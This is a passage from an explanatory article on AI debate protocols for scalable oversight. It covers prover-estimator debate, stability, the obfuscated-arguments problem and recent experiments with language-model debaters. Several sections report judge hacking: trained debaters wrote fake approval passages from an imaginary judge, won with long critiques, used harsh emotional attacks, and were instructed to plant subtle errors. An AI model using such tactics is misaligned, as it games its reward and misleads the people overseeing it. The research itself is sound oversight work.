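Bob has to make his probabilities for the subclaims depend on one another. If he treated the ten subclaims as independent, all ten would come out true in about 35% of draws (0.9¹⁰), which contradicts his 0% for the original claim. Alice could profit by saying "too low". So if the first nine come out true, he gives the tenth 0%. Every draw then contains exactly one false subclaim, and his probabilities are consistent.

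Alice finally picks a leaf and says that 99.9% is too low. The judge finds the leaf true 999 times in 1,000, and each time she gains 0.001. In the remaining case she loses 0.999. Her average gain is

0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same reasoning for any number q of subclaims. If one is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false. Alice will almost always continue with a true subclaim, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 1/q. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate is off by 1/q².

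The approach also works when Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She argues that it has no factor below X and none above X. Without having to factor the number, Bob gives each of these two claims a 50% probability of being true, linked so that exactly one is false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a programmer reviewing a colleague's code. Spotting a bug by reading is hard, but the reviewer can often judge where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If the code is so tangled that its own author doesn't understand it, the reviewer can assign low probabilities that it works, and the author can't show that any of them is unreasonable.

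### When an argument is stable

The same figures are also a problem when Alice is honest. Suppose all 1,000 of her leaves are true, and a dishonest Bob still gives 0%, 90%, 99% and 99.9%. He is completely wrong about her original claim, but he is off by only 0.001 at the leaf the judge checks, so his penalty is very small.

To prevent this, the protocol needs arguments in which Bob can't be badly wrong about the conclusion while being almost right about every subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number ρ (rho). Suppose Bob's overall probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth. An argument is ρ-stable if the probability he then derives for the conclusion is always within ρ × ε of the truth, however he links the subclaims. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

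Li and colleagues illustrate it with the claim that a statistical assumption is justified, which people would accept if most published papers on the subject supported the assumption. Suppose there are twelve papers, the claim holds if more than six support it, and eight do. To overturn the conclusion, Bob has to treat at least two of the eight as unsupportive. If he treats each of the eight this way with probability at most ε, he treats at most 8ε of them as unsupportive on average. Since overturning the conclusion takes at least two, the probability that he overturns it is at most 8ε/2, or 4ε.

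Bob can reach this limit. He sorts the eight papers into four pairs and changes each pair with probability ε, but never two pairs in the same draw. Each paper is then wrong with probability ε and the conclusion is wrong with probability 4ε, so ρ is 4. The same calculation works for larger numbers of papers. If two thirds are in favour, Bob has to change about one sixth of all the papers, and two thirds divided by one sixth is 4.

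The value depends on how much room the argument leaves for error:

| Twelve papers | Changes needed to overturn the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 support the claim, and more than 6 must | 6 | 2 |
| 8 support it, and more than 6 must | 2 | 4 |
| 7 support it, and more than 6 must | 1 | 7 |
| All 12 support it, and all 12 must | 1 | 12 |

The last row describes the kind of argument in the thousand-leaf debate. When every subclaim has to be true, a single error overturns the conclusion, and ρ equals the number of subclaims.

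### Completeness: rising stakes

An honest Alice can win with a stable argument because the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, at least as fast as Bob can shrink his lie.

Suppose her claim is true, and she supports it with eight papers out of twelve as above. She can defend each of those eight in the same way, with eight pieces of evidence out of twelve. The stakes grow by a factor of four, and the debate has two splits before the judge steps in. Bob insists that the claim is false. To be consistent, he makes the smallest errors that would support this:

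| Stage | Stake | Bob's probabilities | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first split | 1/64 | 0% for the claim | 0 |
| First split | 1/16 | 75% for each of the eight true subclaims | 0 |
| Second split | 1/4 | 93.75% for each of the eight true parts of the one she picks | 0 |
| Judge's verdict | 1 | 93.75% for a subclaim that is true | 1/16 |

If Bob had told the truth throughout, Alice would have received only the opening reward of 1/64. Because he lied, she receives 1/16 from him instead. Giving up the lie sooner doesn't reduce that amount. If he gives all the true subclaims 100% at the first split, he contradicts his earlier 0%, and Alice gains 1 × 1/16. If he waits until the second split, he contradicts his earlier 75%, and she gains 0.25 × 1/4, which is also 1/16.

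Alice's strategy is simple. She says "too low" about true claims and "too high" about false ones, and always continues with the subclaim where Bob's overall probability is furthest from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add up the rewards for any set of errors Bob might make. The terms for the middle rounds cancel, and what remains is a loss for Bob that is proportional to the error in his opening estimate. His best reply to an honest Alice is therefore to be honest as well, and this holds even if he has unlimited computation. In a debate with d splits, she can count on an average of at least

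1 / ρᵈ⁺¹

This is the completeness guarantee. It requires a stable argument and an Alice who can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. It doesn't cover an honest Alice who is right by instinct but can't answer questions about the details.

If the stakes grow too slowly for how unstable the argument is, Bob can lose less by lying. In the honest thousand-leaf argument, ρ is 10 at each of three splits. With stakes that grow only fourfold, Bob loses 1/4⁴, or about 0.0039, by admitting the truth, but 0.001 by telling the lie that ends at 99.9%. Raising the growth factor to ten would remove the advantage of lying, but the guaranteed reward for honesty would then be 1 in 10,000.

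### Soundness: estimates that Alice can't improve on

If Alice lies, Bob has to estimate probabilities well enough that she can't find an error in them, though they don't have to be correct. It's unclear whether he can do this with limited computation. He may face subclaims that neither debater can settle, and Alice may have partial knowledge of them.

The proof starts with one fixed strategy for Alice. Bob's initial estimates treat every combination of true and false subclaims as equally likely. We then look for a test that can distinguish his estimates from the true answers, on average over many questions, using only a few calls to Alice's abilities. If such a test exists, we shift the estimates to reduce the difference it detected, then look for another.

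This is online gradient descent, a standard method for reducing errors in small steps. Its guarantees limit how many shifts are needed before no test has an advantage greater than some small number δ. Alice's reward in each round depends on her choices and on the gap between Bob's estimates and the truth, so her strategy amounts to such a test. If she could gain more than 2δ in a round on average, some test would still have an advantage greater than δ.

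She can still earn the opening reward on questions that she answers correctly. Averaged over all questions, her payoff is therefore at most

P(Alice is correct) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is the sum of the small gains that Bob failed to prevent. He can make η as small as he likes by using more computation. In the example with two splits, an Alice who is always honest earns at least 1/64, or about 0.0156. If she answers a fifth of the questions wrongly, she earns at most 0.0125 plus η.

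This guarantee, called soundness, doesn't require stability. Bob can defeat a false argument however fragile it is, so instability makes the protocol less useful but doesn't make it reward lies. Buhl and colleagues say an unstable question gets no answer rather than a false one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the computation Bob needs as the size of a circuit that can call on Alice's abilities at any gate. It grows polynomially with the length of the question and with 1/η, but exponentially with the number of subclaims in a split, q, because Bob has to keep track of every combination of answers. The bound in their proof contains the factor 2³ᑫ, which is about 69 billion for twelve subclaims and has 90 digits for the 99 papers in one of Li and colleagues' examples. These figures are upper limits that a better proof might lower, but the current theorem gives a practical bound only for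 splits into a few subclaims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also point out that nobody can carry out the construction. Each shift requires the true answers, which debate is supposed to find. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and isn't much larger than Alice, but training has to produce him in some other way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report that agents trained on games of this kind settled into degenerate strategies instead.

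Stability strengthens the training signal. Suppose Alice splits her claim into twelve subclaims six times over, which gives about three million leaves. If ρ is 4, the reward for honesty is at least 1 in 16,384. If Bob instead had to guess which single leaf was false, the protocol would separate truth from lies by only about 1 in three million. But if every subclaim has to be true, ρ is 12, and the guarantee is no better than guessing.

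### Alice leads and Bob follows

The prover-estimator theorem uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, whereas the 2018 proposal used Nash equilibria. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and chooses the best reply. The leader's strategy is in equilibrium if the leader could not do better with any other strategy, given the follower's best reply to each.

Alice has to be the leader because the soundness proof builds Bob's estimates around her strategy. If she changed how she lied, the old estimates might contain errors she could exploit, and Bob would need new ones.

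Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two guarantees to show that Alice gives wrong answers to less than a fraction 5ε of the questions in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, where ε is now a small tolerance rather than Bob's error. The result requires an honest Alice to have stable arguments that she fully understands for nearly all questions, with exceptions much rarer than ε. The theorem also suggests updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

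Li and colleagues consider this a much weaker guarantee than one in which a debater has a single strategy that works against any opponent. They also think such a strategy would be easier to reach in training. Buhl and colleagues had already found only weak evidence that training would reach the right equilibrium. Researchers have efficient methods for solving simple leader-follower games whose strategies can be listed in a table, but a debate between language models isn't such a game.

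The guarantee also holds only on average over the questions used in training. On any single question, Bob's estimates may be far off, and lying may be the better strategy. This is a minor problem if the aim is to make honesty the best strategy overall, but a serious one for someone who wants to know whether a particular answer is right. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still believed that an average-case analysis was necessary. Three months later, Li and colleagues, including four of the same people, proved a guarantee that holds for each question.

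### The error in the first version

The theorem in the original 2025 paper was wrong because of how the paper defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now among the paper's authors. The old definition limited the errors in Bob's conditional probabilities, which are his estimates for each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. The new definition limits the errors in his marginal probabilities, which are his overall estimates for each subclaim.

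In the example of the twelve papers, suppose Bob may be wrong by at most 1% about each supporting paper. Under the old definition, this limit applied whatever he had said about the papers before it. The chance that he changes two particular papers in the same draw is then at most 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. There are 28 possible pairs among the eight papers, so he overturns the conclusion in at most 0.28% of draws, and the argument looks extremely stable.

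The debate doesn't force Bob to spread his errors out like this. If he changes the papers in fixed pairs, he is still wrong about each paper only 1% of the time overall, but he overturns the conclusion in 4% of draws. Once he has changed one paper in a pair, he always changes the other, so his conditional error on the second paper is 100%. The old definition didn't account for conditional errors.

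In June 2025, before the correction, Brown-Cohen and Irving explained the protocol in an online forum post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. They describe a stable argument as one in which 90% confidence in each subclaim should produce something like 95% confidence in the conclusion, so errors shrink between the subclaims and the conclusion. The corrected theorem allows errors to grow. With a ρ of 4, a 10% error in the subclaims may become a 40% error in the conclusion, and the rising stakes make up for it.

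### Has the problem gone away?

In a comment on the forum post, Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should be a "substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Barnes also found the paper's title a bit misleading because it refers to avoiding obfuscation. The 2026 version keeps the title, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues write in the abstract that they "mitigate" the problem.

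Irving agreed with Barnes, and thought that experiments since the original human debates had been too underpowered in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments, so nobody had investigated them in detail. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case, asked for an explanation and suggested two. Barnes might have always known that only completeness was at risk, in which case most other people should still change their minds. Or Barnes may have thought that the small circuits in the proof made the result too weak to matter in practice.

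Barnes replied that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post, and that the problem had always been completeness. Barnes had never denied that one could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

This seems to describe correctly what the theorem provides. If Bob can't tell an honest argument with a thousand necessary steps from an obfuscated one with a single false step, he assigns them the same probabilities, and Alice gets little reward for either. This is safer than in 2020, when the judge risked believing both, but it doesn't help an honest expert whose argument is long and fragile.

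Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. It might be rare in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. The honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Or someone might design a protocol that detects when the debaters could easily locate any flaw in an argument. Such a protocol could accept the proof that a primality test works without accepting the false argument about factors.

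When another reader asked for an example of a claim with no stable argument, Barnes pointed to proofs that need every step to be correct. Barnes added that stability trades off against length, and that the debate should be judged by how quickly it produces evidence about who is lying. To test how often stable arguments exist, Pfau suggested questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater would then have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer, and it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

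The main known way to make an argument stable is to use independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if people can support each judgement in an argument with enough independent pieces of evidence, taking a majority vote over the pieces produces a stable version of the argument. The method goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. But the judge can't confirm that the pieces are independent just by asking more questions of the same kind.

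The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* describes what happens when pieces of evidence aren't independent because they share a blind spot, such as a common source. If eleven independent pieces are each wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong less than once in a billion cases. If they are instead all wrong exactly when a shared source is wrong, the majority is wrong in one case in 100. Each piece still has an error rate of 1%, so checking them one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference.

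Charlie Steiner raised the related worry that if human judges always find cheerful claims likely and gloomy ones unlikely, Alice can choose subclaims that exploit the bias. Bob could try to predict the biased judgements, but these may contradict each other, and Alice would then catch him in the contradiction. Irving replied that a systematic bias may undermine even the full procedure that debate is meant to speed up, in which case better debate rules can fix only part of the problem.

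Alice could also reuse a trick from the 2019 debates and give the same word different meanings in different subclaims, as with the displacement of the iceberg. Buhl and colleagues note that cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination. They hoped a later protocol would combine the two.

### New moves and new payoffs

An influence diagram can show most of what the protocol changes. Bob's decisions are now sets of probabilities, and Alice decides where to continue. Each round has its own utility nodes, with arrows from Bob's earlier and later estimates, and the judge's verdict affects only the last of these nodes. In the 2019 diagram, all the reward came from the verdict.

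Under the old rules, the value of Alice's lie depended on whether Bob could find the false leaf. Under the new payoffs, if Bob knows which leaf is false, he gives it 0% and the others 100%, and if he doesn't, he gives each leaf 99.9%. As long as Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, the lie earns her an average of 0 whether or not Bob knows.

The diagram still doesn't show what Alice can work out. A commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Under these rules, she could lead the debate to the false leaf and say that Bob's 99.9% is too high. The judge would agree, and she would earn 0.999 for exposing her own false claim. Irving answered that the theorem assumes two debaters with the same heuristics and similar computing power, such as two copies of one model, and that the approach needs some kind of "B knows what A knows" invariant.

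## 2023 to 2026: what debates between language models show about obfuscation

Language models can now play every role in a debate, so researchers can test by experiment how common obfuscated arguments are in practice. They have tested and trained models in debates on reading comprehension, mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. None of these studies measured how often obfuscated arguments win, and no other published study appears to have done so. Most of the failures researchers found have simpler causes than obfuscation.

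### What would count as evidence

Evidence of obfuscation would be debates in which Bob knows an answer is false but loses because he can't say where the flaw is. Wins and losses alone don't identify these cases. Bob may also lose because he is too weak to realise that the answer is false, or because Alice has learned to exploit the judge so well that pointing out the flaw doesn't help Bob. Exploiting the judge in this way is one form of judge hacking, in which training raises the score the judge gives without raising correctness.

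After a false answer wins, researchers could tell these cases apart with three checks. They could ask Bob privately how likely the answer is to be true. They could then give him about as much computation as Alice used and ask him to find the flawed step. Finally, they could show the judge the real flaw.

| Why the false answer won | Bob knows it is false | Bob can find the flaw | The judge rejects the answer once shown the flaw |
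|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated argument | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weak Bob | No | No | Yes |
| Hacked or stubborn judge | Yes | Yes | No |

The test also needs a task with long arguments that a single error can overturn, since random checks are enough for other arguments. Errors that Alice plants on purpose don't count, because she knows where they are.

The studies of 2023 and 2024 could hardly have met these conditions. Most used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In 2023, Anthropic trained debaters based on its Claude 2 model together with a judge, whose accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports a gain of 4 percentage points from training a small Llama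 model to debate copies of itself, but no such gain from training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) reports mixed results for untrained debaters when the judge could see everything they saw. In a debate about a story, Bob can usually refute a false answer by finding the right passage, so obfuscation is difficult. Anthropic's debaters never saw each other's arguments. Its research plan would have let debates end undecided when neither side made a clear case, as a defence against obfuscated arguments, but in this experiment the judge always had to choose.

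### Training on mathematics with a weaker judge

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a test on harder problems in which the judge lacked ability rather than information. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model's verdict as the reward.

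Alice writes a solution, and Bob, the same model with different instructions, writes a short critique. The judge is a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about two thirds of the problems on its own. It votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. The researchers never train the judge, and they use the true answers only to measure the results.

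| How Alice trains | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, for the judge's approval | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Against Bob, for the judge's approval | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
| Alone, for correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on the true answers. The gain in peak accuracy is only two points, and it is less certain than reported because the statistics treat repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The stability of accuracy after the peak matters more, because on tasks without known answers nobody can see when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

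Without an opponent, Alice learned to write passages in which an imaginary judge and an imaginary Bob approved of her solution. Such passages appeared in about 90% of her solutions before training was a third complete. Meanwhile, the real judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

One of her winning false answers shows how little she had to hide. During the day, a boss puts nine numbered letters, in order, on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, a colleague learns that letter 8 is done. How many typing orders are possible after lunch? Alice argued that any subset of the first seven letters could remain and that letter 9 would come first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But letter 9 might arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary might have typed it before lunch. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of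 k + 1 places or be absent, so the correct total is

Σ C(7, k) × (k + 2) = 704

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k letters from seven, and k runs from 0 to 7. The flaw is one assumption that Alice states openly. The judge simply accepted it.

Bob can catch some of Alice's errors. In a debate about the smallest possible value of an algebraic expression, Alice used a value that satisfied one necessary condition. Bob pointed out in fewer than 100 words that the expression could not reach that value, and the judge ruled against Alice.

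The critic also learned to hack the judge. In early runs without a length limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers limited him to between 50 and 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, describe him as a defence attorney who should attack Alice's answer whether or not it is right. Only her first answer matters after training, so they don't mind if he lies, but they worry that the word limit may stop him from explaining a subtle flaw. The reward also makes his objections less informative. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, he rarely conceded by the end of training, so his objection doesn't show that he knows of a flaw.

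### Two experiments that come close

Kenton and colleagues report no test for obfuscated arguments, but two of their side experiments look a little like one.

In one of them, the researchers told Alice to solve each problem privately and then hide a single subtle error, such as a wrong sign, in the solution she showed the judge. Her early attempts were clumsy, and in one she said that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. As training went on, she stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly, apparently because that was the easier way to win. This is encouraging, since it suggests that the rewards favour correct solutions over planted errors. But it is weak evidence about obfuscation, because Alice would know where a planted error was, and the researchers don't report how often Bob found it.

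The other experiment tested Bob. Kenton and colleagues gave him solutions from a fixed Alice and rewarded him for correctly saying whether each answer was right. He learned this reasonably well, but when they then rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly.

Obfuscation could explain this result, because Bob can tell that an answer is wrong but can't win the debate. The judge could also be the cause. Kenton and colleagues suspect that it gave too noisy a signal or was hard to persuade, but they leave the question to future work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had already warned that a less capable model may be so limited as a judge that the training signal becomes very noisy. It would help to check whether Bob's failed critiques identified the real flaw, because if they did, the judge was at fault.

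Competition mathematics leaves some room for obfuscation, since Bob can solve a problem, get a different answer and still not know where Alice went wrong. But the solutions are short enough for him to check every step. The rules also create a difficulty unrelated to hidden flaws, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, even if the reasoning is flawed. After Bob exposes a bad step, the judge may still have to solve the problem to find out whether the answer is wrong.

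### Better answers from a worse judge

A smaller experiment from July 2026 found that Alice's accuracy rose during training, but it also found judge hacking in the same runs. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from MATH, an older set of competition questions. With this judge, Alice's final accuracy was between what she reached when trained alone on the judge's approval and what she reached when trained on the true answers, although the comparison used only one random seed.

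Meanwhile, the judge got worse. In the four-turn version, it rejected more and more correct solutions after about 50 training steps. Bob had learned to use harsh, emotional language to call every solution inadequate. He often agreed with Alice at first and then attacked her in his last turn, when she could no longer reply.

Alice can improve under such a judge as long as it still accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose Bob's attacks reduce the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 30% for correct answers and from 50% to 10% for wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct answers, but Alice's answer is still 20 percentage points more likely to be accepted if it is correct.

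True answers lost here, whereas obfuscation by Alice would make false answers win. The result is closer to the other half of the 2020 problem, in which a dishonest Bob says that an honest argument must contain a flaw somewhere. But these arguments were short, and the failure came from a weak judge that was swayed by Bob's tone and from rules that gave Bob the last word. Kenton and colleagues also think the problems were too easy for the debaters. The researchers had limited the debaters' private reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of words), probably to make up for this.

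### Choosing the best of many arguments

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selecting arguments instead of changing the model. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. After each exchange, a weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers then favoured the critiques that hurt Alice most and the solutions that held up best against them. This method, called best-of-N, shows roughly where training would push each side. It cost about $500 per question, so the main results cover only 28 questions, including programming problems, coloured-grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 test, and proofs in Lean.

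When the researchers selected solutions only for the judge's approval, accuracy on the programming problems fell as approval rose. Adding a critique countered this on the programming and Lean problems. But on average, Bob's strongest critiques worked no better than ordinary ones. If that holds in real training, much of the benefit of debate comes from having any critic at all.

In the published transcripts, a strong critique and a weak critique of one program tested the same case but got different answers. The program was meant to compute how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree with N branches of length M. It used the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which Alice had guessed and checked against one example. Both critiques tried two branches of length one, for which the formula gives 6. The weaker critique also got 6 and found nothing wrong, and the judge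 gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The stronger critique got 4, and the judge put the chance at 0%.

The right value is 5, because the first step reaches one end and reaching the other end then takes four more steps on average. So the stronger critique was correct that the formula fails in this case, but its arithmetic was wrong, and the judge accepted it anyway.

Another programming problem came closest to producing an obfuscated argument in these experiments. The program must find the cheapest mix of two kinds of machine that can process a given number of products. It uses a search shortcut that is safe only if the cost falls and then rises as the mix changes. Bob correctly said that the cost might not behave this way. But the program gave the right result for every example he worked through, and even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample. Selecting stronger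 critiques lowered Alice's accuracy on this question.

Here Bob suspected the flawed step but couldn't prove it was wrong, even though a counterexample is easy to construct. Suppose one machine processes 10 products and costs 10, the other processes 3 and costs 2, and the factory needs to process 12. Four of the cheaper machines cost 8, but the program's search stops at a mix that costs 12. Bob failed because he was too weak, not because the flaw was intractable. Arcadia Alignment had turned off the model's hidden reasoning to save money, so he had to look for counterexamples in the text that the judge would read. The researchers note that a critic in this position often raises several false objections before reaching a real one, and by then the judge has grown suspicious.

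The debates about code didn't test for obfuscation. Code could in principle provide such a test, because a program can fail on inputs that are extremely hard to find. But these debates used short programs for contest problems, and Bob's instructions forbade him to concede, so we can't tell from his objections whether he knew that a program was wrong.

### When an honest critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let Bob choose his side by reading Alice's answer and saying whether he agrees. Neither debater is trained for the game, and the experiment measures only how well the judge tells correct answers from incorrect ones. In the main baseline, consultancy, Alice defends her answer alone.

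The researchers score the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers and has a maximum of 1. On the puzzles where Claude Opus 4.6 played Alice, a judge who accepted everything would be right 60.8% of the time but would score only 0.378. In June 2026 they added mathematics to the original results on code and logic in a rewritten online post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*:

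| Task | Debaters / judge | Debate | Debate without rebuttals | Alice defends alone | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
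| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. But in mathematics with the gpt-oss models, the judge did just as well when it saw only the answer as when it saw a debate. Letting Alice defend her answer alone made the judge do worse, and adding Bob brought its performance back to the same level.

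In their original study of code and logic, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when Bob was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked his objections. Where debate failed, Bob was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise his objection instead of testing it. With the gpt-oss models on code, the judge did its own checking in 82% of correct verdicts in consultancy and 31% in debate.

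Even the better judges relied heavily on Bob. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when Bob was right and 0.466 when he was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from judges accepting a better classifier's answers without scrutiny. Julian Michael, a co-author of the 2024 self-play study, objected in a comment that the setup was a grader with extra help, because the debaters weren't adversaries.

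The preprint says that the concern about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" because the theory assumes one argument and one rebuttal, with unequal computation. This is unconvincing, because Barnes and Christiano found the problem in debates with many rounds between equally matched people. A better reason is that nothing in the experiment trains Alice to win with a false answer. Bob also doesn't have to find a flaw, because the judge may believe him when he merely disagrees.

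The design does include one of the three checks, because Bob records his opinion before the debate continues. The relevant cases would be those in which Bob correctly rejected Alice's answer but the judge accepted it. Elasky and colleagues don't report whether Bob had found the flaw in those cases.

### Why extra rounds helped in some studies

Rebuttals made almost no difference in Elasky and colleagues' work on code and logic. Wherever debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal raised Alice's accuracy on programming and grid puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. Kenton and colleagues saw no benefit from a rebuttal with their usual judge, but they did see one after they turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words.

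These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge ordinary answers and counted its mistakes. Arcadia Alignment selected the answers the judge rated highest and checked whether they were correct. If a rebuttal changes the verdict on only one answer in 50, the judge's overall score barely moves. But if that answer is false and the judge had rated it highest, best-of-50 selection would have chosen it, so removing it makes a large difference to Arcadia Alignment's measure.

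Bob's role also differed. When he is free to agree, he tells the judge most of what he knows in his first statement. Arcadia Alignment's Bob had to attack every answer, even the correct ones, so the judge needed Alice's rebuttal to learn which attacks were baseless. A weak judge has more to gain from the rebuttal because it can't work this out alone. On the Lean proofs, the rebuttal raised Alice's win rate as her accuracy fell, so it seems to have helped her mislead the judge.

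In these extra rounds, Alice defends the same answer again without splitting any claim into subclaims, so Bob doesn't get a smaller piece to examine. The results therefore concern how well a judge resists persuasion, and they don't show whether a longer recursive debate would help Bob find a hidden flaw. Arcadia Alignment lists recursive protocols as future work.

### Training prover-estimator debate

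The one experiment aimed at the obfuscated arguments problem used recursion. Guan and Hou trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate on QuALITY questions. Two stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the leaves. Bob learned after every batch of debates, and Alice after every fifth batch.

Neither Alice nor Bob improved much. With the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and she behaved so much like the original model that, according to Guan and Hou, a frozen copy would probably have done as well. With the larger models, her reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, her subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Bob put most of his probabilities near 50%, although he could see the whole text.

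In their summary, Guan and Hou say that the agents exploited Bob's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play, but their measurements fit a simpler explanation, that Alice hardly learned anything. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and argue that the models' small size isn't the main cause. But they also list model size as a limitation and suggest that larger models might provide a better test. Training their largest model for 120 iterations took four days.

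Their version also departs from the published protocol. They trained Bob to match the checking models' labels for the subclaims, whereas the protocol gives him the opposite of Alice's reward. They also allowed him to treat subclaims as independent, a mistake that would let Alice profit from her false claim in the thousand-leaf debate.

The failure therefore came from the training, and noisy labels from the checking models made it worse. Guan and Hou ran the experiment because of obfuscation, but they did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. They also kept the debates shallow to save computation, which removed most of the cases where a flaw could be hard to find. They plan to include deep arguments with hidden flaws in future work, but only after the models have learned to play the ordinary game.

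## October 2026: Bob may object that an argument is too fragile, and a proof of the limit

In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to give probabilities that Alice can't improve on, and the only known way to construct them uses the answers that the debate is supposed to find. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same class of questions without requiring estimates from Bob. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of its parts at random for the next round. They also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

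### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a threshold ρ, a number of levels d, and a rule for combining answers, such as a majority vote. Alice then answers the question. Each level has three steps:

1. Alice splits her current claim into subclaims and says whether each one is true or false. If the agreed rule doesn't turn these answers into the claim she is defending, she loses at once.
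2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the figure is above ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, with odds that come from the same calculation. Alice defends her answer to that subclaim at the next level.

After the last level, the judge checks the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer to it is right, and otherwise Bob wins.

This time, a majority of 99 published papers decides the claim that a statistical assumption is justified. Alice says that 66 of them support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she has misreported at least 17. Even if Bob has read none of the papers, he can pick one of her 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of picking one she misreported.

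If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, one misreported paper is enough to make her conclusion false, and Bob's chance of picking it falls to 2%. He then objects that her argument is too fragile, and she loses.

### Two linear programs

The measure of sensitivity comes from query complexity, the study of how many bits of its input an algorithm has to read. A block is any set of subclaims, and it is sensitive if reversing only Alice's answers to the subclaims in it changes the result. The fractional block sensitivity of her argument is the solution to a linear program, a problem that maximizes or minimizes a sum while keeping other sums within limits.

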